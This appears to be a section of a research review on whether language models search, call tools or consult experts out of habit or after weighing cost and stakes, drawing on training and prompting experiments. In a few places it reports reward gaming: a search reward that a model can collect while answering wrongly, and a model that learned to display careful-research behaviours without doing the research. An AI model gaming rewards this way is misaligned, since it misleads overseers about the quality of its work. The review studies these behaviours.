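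### Training with a broken search engine

In one part of the experiment, the researcher broke the search engine during training. One version returned random documents unrelated to the question, and the other returned none.

When searches returned random documents, the average number of searches per question fell from about 1.1 to zero within roughly 150 training steps in all three runs. The irrelevant documents misled the models, so attempts without searches received more reward.

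None of the models learned to stop searching when the results were empty. A base model trained with PPO on Natural Questions went from about 1.1 searches per question to about 3.2. An instruction-following model trained the same way rose to 4.5, then collapsed and stopped producing valid searches. Several others stayed at around one search per question. Random and empty results are equally uninformative, yet the models responded to them differently, so the researcher inferred that the models had no real understanding of when searching is useful.

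That inference is too strong. A goal-directed model had good reason to stop searching when the results were random documents, because they lowered accuracy. Empty results did no harm and searching carried no penalty, so such a model had no reason either to continue or to stop. Continued searching after empty results is therefore only weak evidence of habit.

The models also had little opportunity to learn that the search engine was broken. Search-R1 doesn't train the model to produce the search results, so the model doesn't directly practice predicting them. It can learn about the results only through their effect on reward, and empty results had almost no effect. From the model's perspective, the search engine might work on each new question, so trying different words after an empty result is reasonable when searching carries no penalty.

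But indifference does not explain why the number of searches tripled, since an indifferent agent has no reason to search more. The researcher suggests that PPO kept exploring new behaviour and that nothing in the reward discouraged it. Random drift should reduce the number of searches in some runs and increase it in others. The number rose in two PPO runs on Natural Questions and stayed at around one for a base model trained with PPO on HotpotQA. Three runs are too few to distinguish drift from a consistent pressure to search more.

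The algorithms may also differ in how much they drift. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) explains that GRPO gives neither positive nor negative credit when every attempt at a question fails. A small model without search results will often fail every time, which may be why the GRPO models' rate of searching stayed flat. PPO compares each attempt with an estimated reward, so it can still change the model when every attempt fails, and errors in the estimate could make useless behaviour more common.

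The empty searches may have improved the answers slightly, because each one gave the model another chance to write out its reasoning before it answered. The researcher could check this by giving the models extra rounds of reasoning without a search tool. If the extra rounds raised accuracy as much as the empty searches did, then searching was useful to the models because it allowed more reasoning, even when it returned no information.

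### Making each call cost something

If useless calls persist because they carry no penalty, adding one should remove them. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* with a different tool, a Python interpreter that models could use to solve mathematics problems.

Zeng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models with an outcome-only reward. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The researchers describe this increase as 65%, but that figure appears to come from another of their comparisons. On easy problems, reward-trained models averaged 1.42 calls, 65% more than the 0.86 averaged by ordinary open models.

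Some of the extra calls may have been worthwhile. After both imitation and reward training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 40.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, up from 10.4%. To find out how many calls it needed, Zeng and colleagues continued the training with a new reward. A right answer earned 1 minus 0.05 for each call, and a wrong answer earned −1, so a call was still worth making if it raised the chance of a right answer by 2.5 percentage points.

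Averaged over three sets of problems, the model's rounds of calls fell 66.7%, from 5.1 to 1.7, and its accuracy fell 1.1 points. A 32-billion-parameter model's rounds fell 60.7%, from 2.8 to 1.1, and it became slightly more accurate. The effect was clearest on a set of grade-school problems, where the smaller model went from 2.2 rounds to 0.3 and still got 92% right. On the 2024 AIME problems, the smaller model halved its calls, but its accuracy dropped from 40.0% to 35.8%.

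The experiment is good evidence that outcome-only reward sustains unneeded calls, at least for this tool. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to search engines. The experiment also doesn't show that the calls were habitual, because a goal-directed model would make fewer calls once they reduced its reward, and retraining would weaken a habit too. Zeng and colleagues themselves describe overuse under an outcome-only reward as rational.

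Zeng and colleagues' own results on easy problems are hard to reconcile with that description. In each of the three groups of models they tested, average accuracy on these problems was 3.3 to 14.5 points lower when the tool was available. A model with accurate expectations would avoid calls that make its answers worse, even if calling the tool carried no penalty. The true loss is probably somewhat smaller, because they classed a problem as easy if the model had done well on it without the tool, and some of those good scores will have been luck. Habit could explain the harmful calls, but so could models underestimating their own knowledge, which is the explanation Zeng and colleagues favour.

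### Paying models to search

Some developers have gone further and rewarded searching itself. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did so in the first of two training stages. On 350 practice questions, the model earned 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for using the right format. Because its answer did not count, the model could look up something it already knew, answer wrongly, and still earn the full reward.

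Song and colleagues rewarded searching in the first stage because, without that stage, their Llama model learned to answer every question from memory. In the second stage, they rewarded good answers instead. The first stage is the closest search training comes to teaching a rat to press a lever, because the model is rewarded for searching when a question appears, whether or not it needs the information.

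Other training methods reward searching as well as the answer. *SIGHT* (2026) adds a bonus of 0.1 if the model searched and its answer was at least partly right. A model that can answer perfectly from memory therefore earns 1 if it does so and 1.1 if it first runs a search it doesn't need. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), a method called ReZero rewards the model for trying again, and Pangu DeepDiver rewards extra search calls. *R²-Searcher* (2026) instead penalizes "lazy" searching, because without the penalty a model may stop after one search.

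These rewards make unnecessary searching unsurprising, but a goal-directed model could respond to them as readily as a habitual one. Needless searching that continued after the rewards stopped would be better evidence of habit. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) compares R1-Searcher, which made between 2.2 and 2.6 searches per question, with a successor that also learns to memorise what it has looked up. The successor made between 1.2 and 2.1 searches with similar accuracy, so some of the original model's searches were avoidable. But Search-R1, which was not given these rewards, made between 3.1 and 3.7, so the rewards can't be the only cause of unnecessary searching.

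Prompts encourage searching too. The training prompt in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) allows unlimited searches, though it also tells the model to answer directly once it needs no more knowledge. OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 describes the model as thorough by default when it gathers context, and suggests setting a fixed limit on tool calls. The guide also reports that the makers of the code editor Cursor had been telling models to be thorough, which led GPT-5 to search repeatedly on small tasks it could have handled from its own knowledge. A model that searches too much after being told to be thorough may be following the instruction, so tests for habit need a neutral prompt.

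### Copying recorded research

In imitation training, a model learns to copy what a researcher did at each point, but the recording may not show why the researcher did it.

An early example is WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021 from its language model GPT-3. The model learned to imitate people who answered about 6,000 questions using a simple text-based web browser. They had to support their answers with passages from web pages, so they had to look things up even when they already knew the answer. Training data like this contains many examples of searching and hardly any of deciding not to search.

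A model can learn a bad search habit by imitating a sensible demonstrator. Suppose someone looks up the capital of Australia because they are unsure of it. A model trained on the recording may already be able to name the capital, so it learns to search whenever it sees a similar question. To learn the demonstrator's rule of searching when unsure, the model would need recordings whose searches matched the gaps in its own knowledge.

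More recent training mostly uses recordings of other models. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, collected research runs by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept the runs in which it checked information against several sources, judged their reliability, changed its search strategy and corrected its own mistakes. These runs averaged 6.8 steps, compared with 4.6 for a random selection. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate the runs they had kept. Afterwards it searched more times per question, and the increase was larger than when it imitated the random selection.

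Jin and colleagues also trained one version of the model only on thorough runs that ended in a wrong answer, and another only on thorough runs that ended in a right one. After the same reward training, the two versions scored 23.5 and 23.6 overall on a set of web research tasks, so copying thorough research helped the model about as much when the research had failed as when it had succeeded. This fits the idea that models learn a way of working by imitation, whether or not the work they copy succeeded.

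But imitating the thorough runs helped. A model that did so before its reward training scored 22.3, compared with 13.9 for one that had only the reward training. This imitation can improve results on hard tasks and still cause needless searches on easy ones.

Jin and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward for each of the four behaviours that the model displayed. The model then displayed them much more often, but it performed worse than with the ordinary reward. They suspect that it had learned to imitate careful research without actually doing it.

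The largest increase in tool use comes from *WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, without reward, on recordings of a model answering a question, checking its answer with further tool calls, and trying again if the answer was wrong. The tools included a search engine, a web page reader and a program for running code. The table gives the results on HotpotQA.

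| Model size | Tool calls before imitation | Tool calls after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 4.31 | 12.40 | 44.7% | 41.2% |
| 7 billion | 2.95 | 9.23 | 52.0% | 46.1% |
| 14 billion | 3.57 | 13.43 | 62.9% | 68.8% |

Each model made about three or four times as many calls as before. The two smaller models became less accurate, which means much of their extra activity was useless or harmful. They may have learned the routine of checking without the ability to use what they found. The largest model's accuracy rose by about six points.

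He and colleagues then gave the largest model reward training. Its calls fell from 13.43 to 7.91 per question, and its accuracy rose to 70.9%. Here, reward training reduced the heavy tool use that imitation had produced. The reward was not based on outcomes alone, since it also penalised very long outputs and repeated attempts at an answer. Even so, the model settled into a range of about five to eight calls and rarely made fewer, as one might expect if training had shortened a routine without removing it.

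### How well researchers have separated imitation from reward

The comparison by He and colleagues is the cleanest evidence that imitation alone can increase tool use, because the models were the same before and after and received no reward in between. Jin and colleagues' results also support this, because in their small model, at least, thoroughness came from the recordings and not from the reward. With reward training alone, the model checked its sources slightly less often than before, and the share of its runs in which it corrected a mistake fell from 39.7% to 11.2%.

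But imitation doesn't always lead to more searching. Song and colleagues trained models on 4,768 recorded runs, about 90% of which included a search. These models relied more on memory than models trained with reward did, and they often searched at the wrong moment. What a model learns depends on how the recorded researcher worked, not just on whether it searched.

The effects of reward and imitation are also harder to separate than they appear, because the recordings came from other models. If reward training taught Gemini 2.5 Flash to search heavily, a model trained to copy it would learn through imitation a habit that reward produced. Researchers could test this by having models with and without reward training answer the same questions, then training identical models on each set of recordings. None of these experiments did this or compared recordings of people with recordings of models.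 Commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through both kinds of training, and their developers have not published enough to show how much of their searching comes from each.

### People collect useless information too

If models learn to research by copying people, they may also copy people's mistakes. Psychologists have found that people often seek information that can't affect what they should do.

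Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988) studied this with imaginary medical cases. In one, a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease called globoma, and otherwise has one of two other diseases. Each disease requires a different treatment. A test is always positive for the second disease and always negative for the third, but for globoma either result is equally likely. Suppose the second and third diseases each have a 10% chance. A positive result then rules out the third disease and leaves the chance of globoma at 40 / (40 + 10), which is still 80%. A negative result rules out the second disease and also leaves globoma at 80%. The doctor should treat globoma whatever the result, so the test is worthless, yet many participants thought it was worth doing.

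Bastardi and Shafir (1998) found that people who wait for useless information may then act on it. In one scenario, a loan officer is considering an otherwise good applicant who has failed to pay a debt. Most participants who learned at the outset that the debt was $5,000 rejected the application. Others learned that it was either $5,000 or $25,000 and that they could wait to find out which. Most chose to wait, and when they learned that it was $5,000, they were more inclined to approve the loan than those who had known the amount from the start. Waiting had apparently made the smaller amount seem like good news.

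No experiment has traced a model's excess searches to such mistakes in human recordings. The studies also don't show that people gather useless information out of habit, because the participants considered unfamiliar cases and decided that the information was worth having. They may have been pursuing a goal but misjudging what would help. A model that learned from them could acquire the same poor judgement and search too much because it overestimated how much the information would serve its goal.

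### Reward can also train planning

The main reply to the habit explanation is that the same training can produce real planning. A fixed reaction to the form of a question may be enough when the question needs only one lookup. But when it needs several facts, the second search depends on the result of the first, and a model that tracks which facts are still missing will get more answers right. Reward will then strengthen this tracking, even though it scores only the final answer.

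Song and colleagues give an example in which a reward-trained model seems to plan its searches. Asked when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died, the model divided the task in two. It searched for the king's name, found William IV, and then searched for the date of his death. A model trained by imitation assumed the king was George III, searched only for the date of his death, and took the result as confirmation. It looked up the wrong king because it had not worked out what it didn't know. Song and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a difference, so it doesn't show how often reward-trained models plan in this way.

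Training on harder questions also led the model to search more and raised its average accuracy from 58.8% to 60.8%. The larger Search-R1 models searched more when a question needed several facts. Together, these results suggest that rewarding only outcomes can teach a model to search where it helps.

The reward shapes searching much less on questions the model can already answer. A model that plans its searches and one that searches by reflex both answer these questions correctly and earn the same reward, so the reward does not train the reflex away. The same model could therefore plan its searches on hard questions and search out of habit on easy ones, where most needless searches occur.

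## Whether search responds to cost and stakes

The decision rule behind the goal-directed explanation predicts exactly how cost and stakes should trade off. Dividing it by the stakes, S, gives

q − p > c / S

Here p is the chance of a right answer without the search, q is the chance with it, and c is the cost of the search. Only the ratio of cost to stakes matters, so a model that loses 0.02 points per search when a right answer earns 1 point should make the same choices when it loses 0.2 points per search and a right answer earns 10. A habit of searching shouldn't change with cost or stakes, unless the numbers or the words around them act as a cue.

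### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

No published experiment seems to have tested this scaling prediction on search. The closest test, in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received no penalty and the other received 10.

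In each game, two copies of the same model played ten rounds. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by one of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000 and kept the rest of the prompt the same. This is like switching from kilometres to metres, so a model whose only goal was to minimise its penalties should have played the same way at every scale. But across 10,000 games, the five commercial models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, changed how often they cooperated substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions.

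The models may have responded to more than the penalties. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and called each player either cooperative or selfish, and these details stayed the same as the penalties grew. A model that also gave weight to loyalty might accept a penalty of 0.1 to stay loyal but not one of 10,000. Still, the result suggests that a model that searches more when the stakes rise tenfold may be weighing the stakes or may just be reacting to a bigger number.

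### Paying for an expert who can only lose points

Researchers have tested the effect of cost much more thoroughly, though with an expert in place of a search engine. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave 2,291 multiple-choice questions to seven models from Alibaba, Google and Hugging Face. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters.

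For each question, the model could choose one of four answers or consult an expert, whose answer then replaced its own. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer earned 0, whether it came from the model or the expert. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed fee (0, 0.1 or 0.2 points) and a penalty for waiting (six levels from 0 to 1.5 points). Each model answered every question under all 54 combinations.

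To work out what a score-maximising model would do, the researchers measured each model's confidence with a separate prompt that didn't mention the expert, then adjusted it to match how often the model was right. The model should consult the expert when its confidence is lower than the expert's accuracy minus the fee and the waiting cost. For example, an 80% accurate expert with no fee and a waiting cost of 0.1 is worth 0.7 points, so the model should consult if it is less than 70% confident.

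At the highest waiting cost, consulting the expert loses points whatever the model believes about itself or the expert, because a right answer from the expert earns at most −0.5 points and the model's own wrong answer earns 0. All seven models still consulted, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Consulting was also a mistake at a waiting cost of 0.8, where even a 95% accurate expert with no fee is worth only 0.15 points and a random guess is worth 0.25. There the models consulted on 20.3% to 96.2% of trials.

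The table compares the change in consulting that the rule predicts with the change that You and colleagues observed. Ranges show the lowest and highest values across models, in percentage points.

| What changed | Predicted change in consulting | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rose from 0 to 0.1 points | −15.6 to −10.1 | −0.6 to +14.4 |
| Waiting cost rose from 0 to 1.5 points | Falls to zero | −0.6 to +15.1 |
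| Accuracy of a free expert rose from 60% to 95% | +42.0 to +72.4 | −4.3 to +5.6 |

Four of the models consulted the expert 12 to 14 percentage points more often when it had a cost than when it was free. Only Google's Gemma-4-E4B clearly consulted less as the waiting cost rose from 0.1 to 1.5 points, and its rate fell only from 62% to 56%.

You et al. also ran a simpler version on 46 models from nine developers, with an 80% accurate expert and no fixed fee. At the highest waiting cost, where consulting was the losing choice, 28 of the models consulted on clearly more than 5% of questions, and 16 of those on clearly more than half. The failure is common, but the other 18 models may have avoided it almost entirely. The 46 included two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers also tested with a 95% accurate expert. They plot the results for these two models without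 stating any rates, and the detailed experiments all use much smaller models.

Another experiment came closer to real search because the models had to make a tool call to get help. Eight small models could answer trivia questions themselves or call Qwen3-32B, a larger model that was right 64% of the time. When the penalty for waiting rose from 0.1 to 1.5 points, the share of questions on which they called it changed by between −6.6 and +2.4 percentage points, while the rule predicted falls of 15.8 to 100 percentage points. Gemma-4-E4B still called the larger model on 90.3% of questions when every call lost at least half a point.

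### What the models might have wanted instead of points

A model may not be optimizing for the points described in a prompt. Training rewards models for correct answers, and an expert's correct answer is still correct when it earns −0.5 points. If the models were optimizing for correctness regardless of points, consulting the expert was not a mistake, even when it deducted the most points.

If the models' goal was to answer correctly, they should have consulted a free expert far more often when its accuracy rose from 60% to 95%. The largest increase was 5.6 percentage points, and four of the seven models consulted slightly less. This counts against the goal-directed explanation more than the guaranteed losses do, because it applies whether the models' goal was to earn points or to answer correctly.

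All seven models consulted the expert more often on questions where they were less confident. With no waiting cost, they consulted on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% in their most confident tenth. So their decisions seem to have depended on their chance of being right, but hardly at all on what the expert could add or what consulting would cost.

We would expect this pattern from partly goal-directed models, but a habit could also explain it. The habit could be triggered by the model's own uncertainty rather than by a word in the question, if training mostly rewarded or demonstrated searching on questions that the model found hard. Such a habit would be useful in ordinary conditions and would persist when the price of searching made it harmful.

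### Prices as cues

Neither habit nor goal-directed search, in its simple form, predicts that a model will consult an expert more when consulting carries a penalty. You et al. found a likely reason by changing the prompt's wording. In one version, models lost no points for consulting, and the prompt added only that the expert would reply after 0 seconds. Five of the seven models then consulted more often, by up to 23 percentage points. The added sentence gave them no reason to consult more, but it drew attention to the expert.

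Another version deducted the points when models answered by themselves, which should make consulting more attractive. If the models were weighing the consequences, moving the deduction should have changed their response a lot. In six of the seven models, the response changed less than the rule predicted. Qwen3-32B, the largest, came close to the prediction, but its response moved in the opposite direction from the prediction when the deduction applied only to its wrong answers.

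The high rates of consulting may partly reflect some models favouring the digit 5, which always meant consulting the expert in the main experiment. In a follow-up with 512 science questions, the researchers rotated the labels. At the highest waiting cost, with an 80% accurate expert, Gemma-4-E4B consulted on 12.3% of the questions and SmolLM3-3B on 6.9%, though Qwen3-4B still consulted on 58.3%. The questions also differed from those in the main experiment, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the labels. Raising the waiting cost from 0.1 to 1.5 points still reduced consulting by at most 2.1 percentage points in these three models, compared with predicted falls of 14.5 to 41.8.

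The seven models were also not a random sample, because You et al. kept only models that consulted a free, 80% accurate expert between 5% and 95% of the time. This left room for the rate to move in either direction, but it excluded models that almost always or almost never asked for help.

### Wanting the points but failing at the arithmetic

The models may have had the goal of a high score but been unable to work out which choice would earn it. You et al. tested this with a purely numerical task. The prompt gave the model its own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost of consulting the expert, and the model had to pick the action with the higher expected score. The seven models chose correctly on 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, while always picking the same action would have been correct on 50%. When the prompt supplied the expected scores of both actions, the models chose correctly on 83.4%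 to 99.7% of trials.

So the models could usually pick the larger of two scores but often failed to calculate them. They had little chance to calculate, because the researchers had switched off reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its thinking before it replies, and took the decision from the probabilities of the first token. These results are therefore better evidence of a model's immediate reaction than of what it would do with time to think.

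Poor arithmetic doesn't explain everything. In one version of the main task, the prompt stated the expected score from consulting, so the model only had to compare that number with its confidence. When the first small cost lowered the number, all seven models still consulted more often, by 0.7 to 12 percentage points.

In the follow-up with science questions, giving three models a table with both their confidence and the expected score from consulting made their own answers 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points less accurate. No model's score improved by a statistically significant amount. Unrelated text of the same length did much less harm.

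You et al. used activation patching on the same three models to test whether the cost affected the decision at all. This method copies part of a model's hidden state, the numbers inside it at a given step, from one run into another. They ran the same question with and without a cost, replaced the state at one point in the prompt with the state from the other run, and checked whether the model's preference for consulting shifted as if the prompt had changed.

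In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, copying the states worked both at the number that stated the cost and at the end of the prompt. Across all comparisons of costs and wordings, 18 of 36 gave significant shifts in the predicted direction both ways. The cost therefore influenced both models' decisions, but in the wrong direction, since introducing it made them consult more. This fits the idea that a cost can act as a cue to consult. It doesn't establish what the copied states represent, and they may carry more than the cost.

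### Learning from prices

You et al. then trained three of the models to make better choices, using three training methods. They measured regret, the points a model can expect to lose by not taking the better option. Regret fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041.

However, the models became less consistent after training. An expert who is 95% accurate and costs 0.25 points is worth 0.70 points, and so is one who is 80% accurate and costs 0.10. A model whose goal is to earn points should treat the two offers alike. When given groups of three equivalent offers, the models made differing decisions in 5% to 10% of the groups before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards.

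The untrained models were probably consistent because their behavior depended little on the terms. Training made them respond to the terms but did not teach them to trade accuracy against cost at the right rate. The trained models are therefore an improvement, but they still don't make the calculation that the goal-directed explanation describes.

Much of the reduction in regret may not have required weighing costs against benefits. In one control, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on decisions that did not match the terms in the prompt, so it could not learn how to respond to those terms. Its regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% when the decisions matched. When the researchers deducted points for answering alone instead of for consulting, this model's regret rose above its level before training. Training had probably replaced its habit of consulting with a habit of answering nearly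 everything by itself, which works well only when consulting is usually not worthwhile.

Training that penalises search leaves a similar ambiguity. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, reward correct answers and penalise searches, so that a model's decision to search can serve as a sign that it doesn't know the answer. Such training can make search more selective. To find out whether the model has learned to weigh the penalty, researchers would have to change the penalty after training and see whether the model adjusts how often it searches.

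A simple program outside the model can do the weighing instead. In the trivia experiment, You and colleagues kept the models' and the expert's answers the same and had a program choose between them using the expected-score rule. The program scored 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models' own choices. It did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of the model's confidence in each answer. The models therefore lost most of these points because their general policy was wrong, not because they misjudged individual questions.

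### Time to reason and known probabilities

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) examined how models behave when they have time to reason and know the relevant probabilities. They began with a puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1 point. The model can guess at once or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the prize's value by a discount factor γ. The best policy is to guess if the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box.

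Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Guessing at once is worth 0.6 points on average. If γ is 0.8, checking the most likely box first is better. The model has a 60% chance of finding the prize there and earning 0.8 points. Otherwise, a second check shows where the prize is, and the model earns 0.64 points. Checking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.64, or about 0.74 points. If γ is 0.5, checking first is worth at most 0.45 points, so the model should guess at once.

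Qwen3-8B, a small open model, needed both the ability to reason and probabilities stated in the prompt to do well on 100 such puzzles. It followed the best policy in 94% of them with both, 23% with reasoning alone, and 20% with the probabilities alone.

The gap between 20% and 94% is more informative than the gap between 23% and 94%, because nobody can follow the best policy reliably without knowing the probabilities. The model had the same information in the 20% and 94% cases, so the ability to reason accounts for the gap. Even a small model, then, can weigh a cost against a benefit when the problem is stated explicitly. A model that fails such tests with reasoning switched off may therefore still be capable of goal-directed search.

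Ding and colleagues next used 1,000 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The model could answer from memory or retrieve documents once before answering. A right answer from memory earned 1 point, and a right answer after retrieval earned a stated fraction of a point, between 0.10 and 0.65. The prompt in the last row of the table also gave the model estimates of its chance of being right with and without retrieval.

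| How the model decided | Questions with retrieval | Right answers | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Own choice, no reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Own choice, with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Own choice, with reasoning and probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Without reasoning, the model retrieved almost every time, however much retrieval reduced the value of the answer. Reasoning cut retrieval by more than a third, but the model still responded only weakly to this penalty. Ding and colleagues found that it often answered if a plausible answer came to mind and retrieved if none did. Giving the model the probabilities slightly increased retrieval overall. It retrieved much more than before when the penalty was small and less when it was large, as the goal-directed explanation predicts,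 but it gained few points.

Underconfidence in its own knowledge is unlikely to explain why the model retrieved so often here. Before Ding and colleagues corrected the model's stated confidence, it was off by an average of 62 percentage points. The model answered less than a quarter of the questions correctly from memory, so most of that error must have been overconfidence. A model that acted on such high confidence would rarely have given up at least a third of a point to retrieve documents. Either its stated confidence did not control its choice, or it did not take the lost points into account when choosing.

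In the third task, the model had to write code to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test details of the format first or try the code straight away. Each test and each attempt reduced the final reward by an amount that varied from case to case. Ding and colleagues trained the model on this discounted reward, whereas a reward based only on the outcome would not have penalized unnecessary steps. Training raised the model's average reward from 0.229 to 0.259 and reduced the average number of tests per task from 2.67 to 2.13.

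Yet the trained model always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, even when attempts had a low cost relative to tests. So a reward that includes costs can still produce a fixed routine. When the researchers also gave the model estimated probabilities for the file's format, it sometimes tried the code first, and it continued to adapt to the costs after training. In this case, the model seems to have tested out of habit because it lacked the information it needed to make a better decision.

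### Raising the stakes

There is much less evidence on stakes. Dong and colleagues' value-of-information experiment, which compared a guess worth 1 point with a diagnosis worth 10, shows how hard it is to change the stakes without changing anything else. The table gives the average number of questions the agent asked under their stopping rule and when the language model chose when to stop.

| Model | Who decided when to stop | Animal (1 point) | Disease (10 points) |
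|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Rule, 0.01 points per question | 11.8 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Rule, 0.05 points per question | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | The model | 17.8 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rule, 0.01 points per question | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rule, 0.05 points per question | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The model | 4.8 | 6.4 |

In most rows, the agent asked fewer questions when the stakes were ten times higher. The main reason is probably that the higher-stakes task, diagnosis, had only 15 possible diseases, while the other task had 100 possible animals. Ideal yes-or-no questions can identify the disease in four steps and the animal in seven. The agent also started each diagnosis with a record of a real conversation between a doctor and a patient. The two tasks therefore differed in difficulty, subject and starting information as well as in stakes.

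Comparing prices within each task avoids this problem. When the price per question rose fivefold, the rule cut Gemini's questions about animals by half but its questions about diseases by only 8%. This is what we would expect if search depends on the ratio of cost to stakes, because 0.05 points is a twentieth of the value of identifying the animal but only a two-hundredth of the value of the diagnosis. GPT-4.1's number of questions barely changed in either task.

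Two dialogues illustrate how stakes affect when questioning stops. In one, about an animal, the rule ended the questioning after eight questions, when the model was only 55% confident in its correct guess, an alpaca. A fixed threshold of 90% would have needed 17 questions to reach the same guess. In the other, a medical case, the threshold ended the questioning after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome, while the rule allowed it to continue to the thirteenth and led to the correct diagnosis, constipation.

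Even an agent that follows an explicit rule can ask too many questions. When Dong and colleagues raised the penalty to 0.20 points per question, the agent using Gemini scored −0.96, which was worse than if it had asked nothing. The rule relied on the model's own estimates of how much each question would help, and those estimates must have been too high.

The prompts for the guessing game didn't mention the 1 and 10 points, so when the models chose their own stopping point, they had no stated payoff to respond to.

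### How people respond to stakes

A language model may count as goal-directed even if it follows the rule no more closely than people do, so people are a useful comparison. In *Act or Clarify*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) studied when people ask for clarification before they act.

In one experiment, 125 participants imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender which drinks are available. The bartender could list every drink, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted. Participants asked more often when they didn't know which kind the customer preferred and there were many drinks, but this uncertainty made no clear difference when there were few.

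The researchers explain the pattern with expected regret, which is how much worse the best immediate action is, on average, than acting with full information. They gave a perfectly suitable answer a value of 1 and estimated that listing every drink lowers that value by 0.32 when there are many drinks and by 0.11 when there are few. If the bartender has no idea what the customer wants, listing everything is the best immediate action, so these figures are also the expected regret. If one kind of drink has an 83% chance of being right, naming only that kind has an expected regret of 0.17, which is better than reading out the long list but worse than reading out the short one. Uncertainty therefore nearly doubles the expected regret when the list is long, from 0.17 to 0.32, but leaves it at 0.11 when the list is short.

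The other experiment varied the consequences of a mistake. Participants imagined that a friend had asked them to do something, such as fetch a pot from a cabinet, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to respond in various ways. If there was more than one cabinet, they might open the wrong one. In a scenario with more serious consequences, they might break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

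People's ratings for asking a question rose by about 20 points when a request had two possible interpretations instead of one, but a third interpretation made no difference. Raising the stakes of a mistake increased the rating by only about 4.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 8.5. People did respond to the stakes, but much less than to whether the request was ambiguous. The small models in the experiment by You and colleagues were also more sensitive to their own uncertainty than to the payoffs. A weak response to payoffs is therefore not unique to machines, although people would be unlikely to pay for advice that was certain to leave them worse off.

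Higher stakes don't always lead people to look for more information. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked an AI for advice less often when money depended on their answers. They may have trusted their own judgement more, or taken the task more seriously and preferred to think for themselves. A model could search less at higher stakes for similar reasons, so researchers would need to know how reliable the model rated the search.

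### The word "important"

The sledgehammer experiment changed the scene as well as the stakes, and the same problem would be worse with language models. The obvious way to raise the stakes for a model is to tell it that the question is important. But models learn from text in which people who call something important go on to treat it thoroughly. A model could therefore have learned to treat the word "important" as a cue to search more, as it might a proper name or a date, without representing the consequences of a mistake.

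Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, separated wording from consequences, though they measured writing quality rather than the amount of searching. They first asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as which country's people to save or which policy to adopt. Each model's choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices.

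The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in the outcome, which the model had ranked high in one and low in the other. Judges who could not see the promise compared the two entries.

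The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. In another comparison, the researchers kept the outcome the same and added a passage to one prompt about how important the competition was and how necessary it was to do well. The entries written with this passage won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. These entries also tended to be longer.

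If search works like writing, a model told that a question is important will search more, and a model offered a larger payoff in otherwise identical words may not. This inference calls for caution because the models may not have believed that a sponsor would save anyone's life because of an essay. A model may also prefer an outcome when asked to choose but not otherwise care about it. And the models wrote somewhat worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore consequences completely.

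A model that responds to the word "important" may be pursuing a goal rather than following a habit. The word is evidence that the user wants more effort, and a model that aims to satisfy the user should then try harder. The block-building experiment by Everitt and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers after encouragement, but it may have inferred what the researchers wanted or reacted to an encouraging phrase.

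### How to change only the stakes

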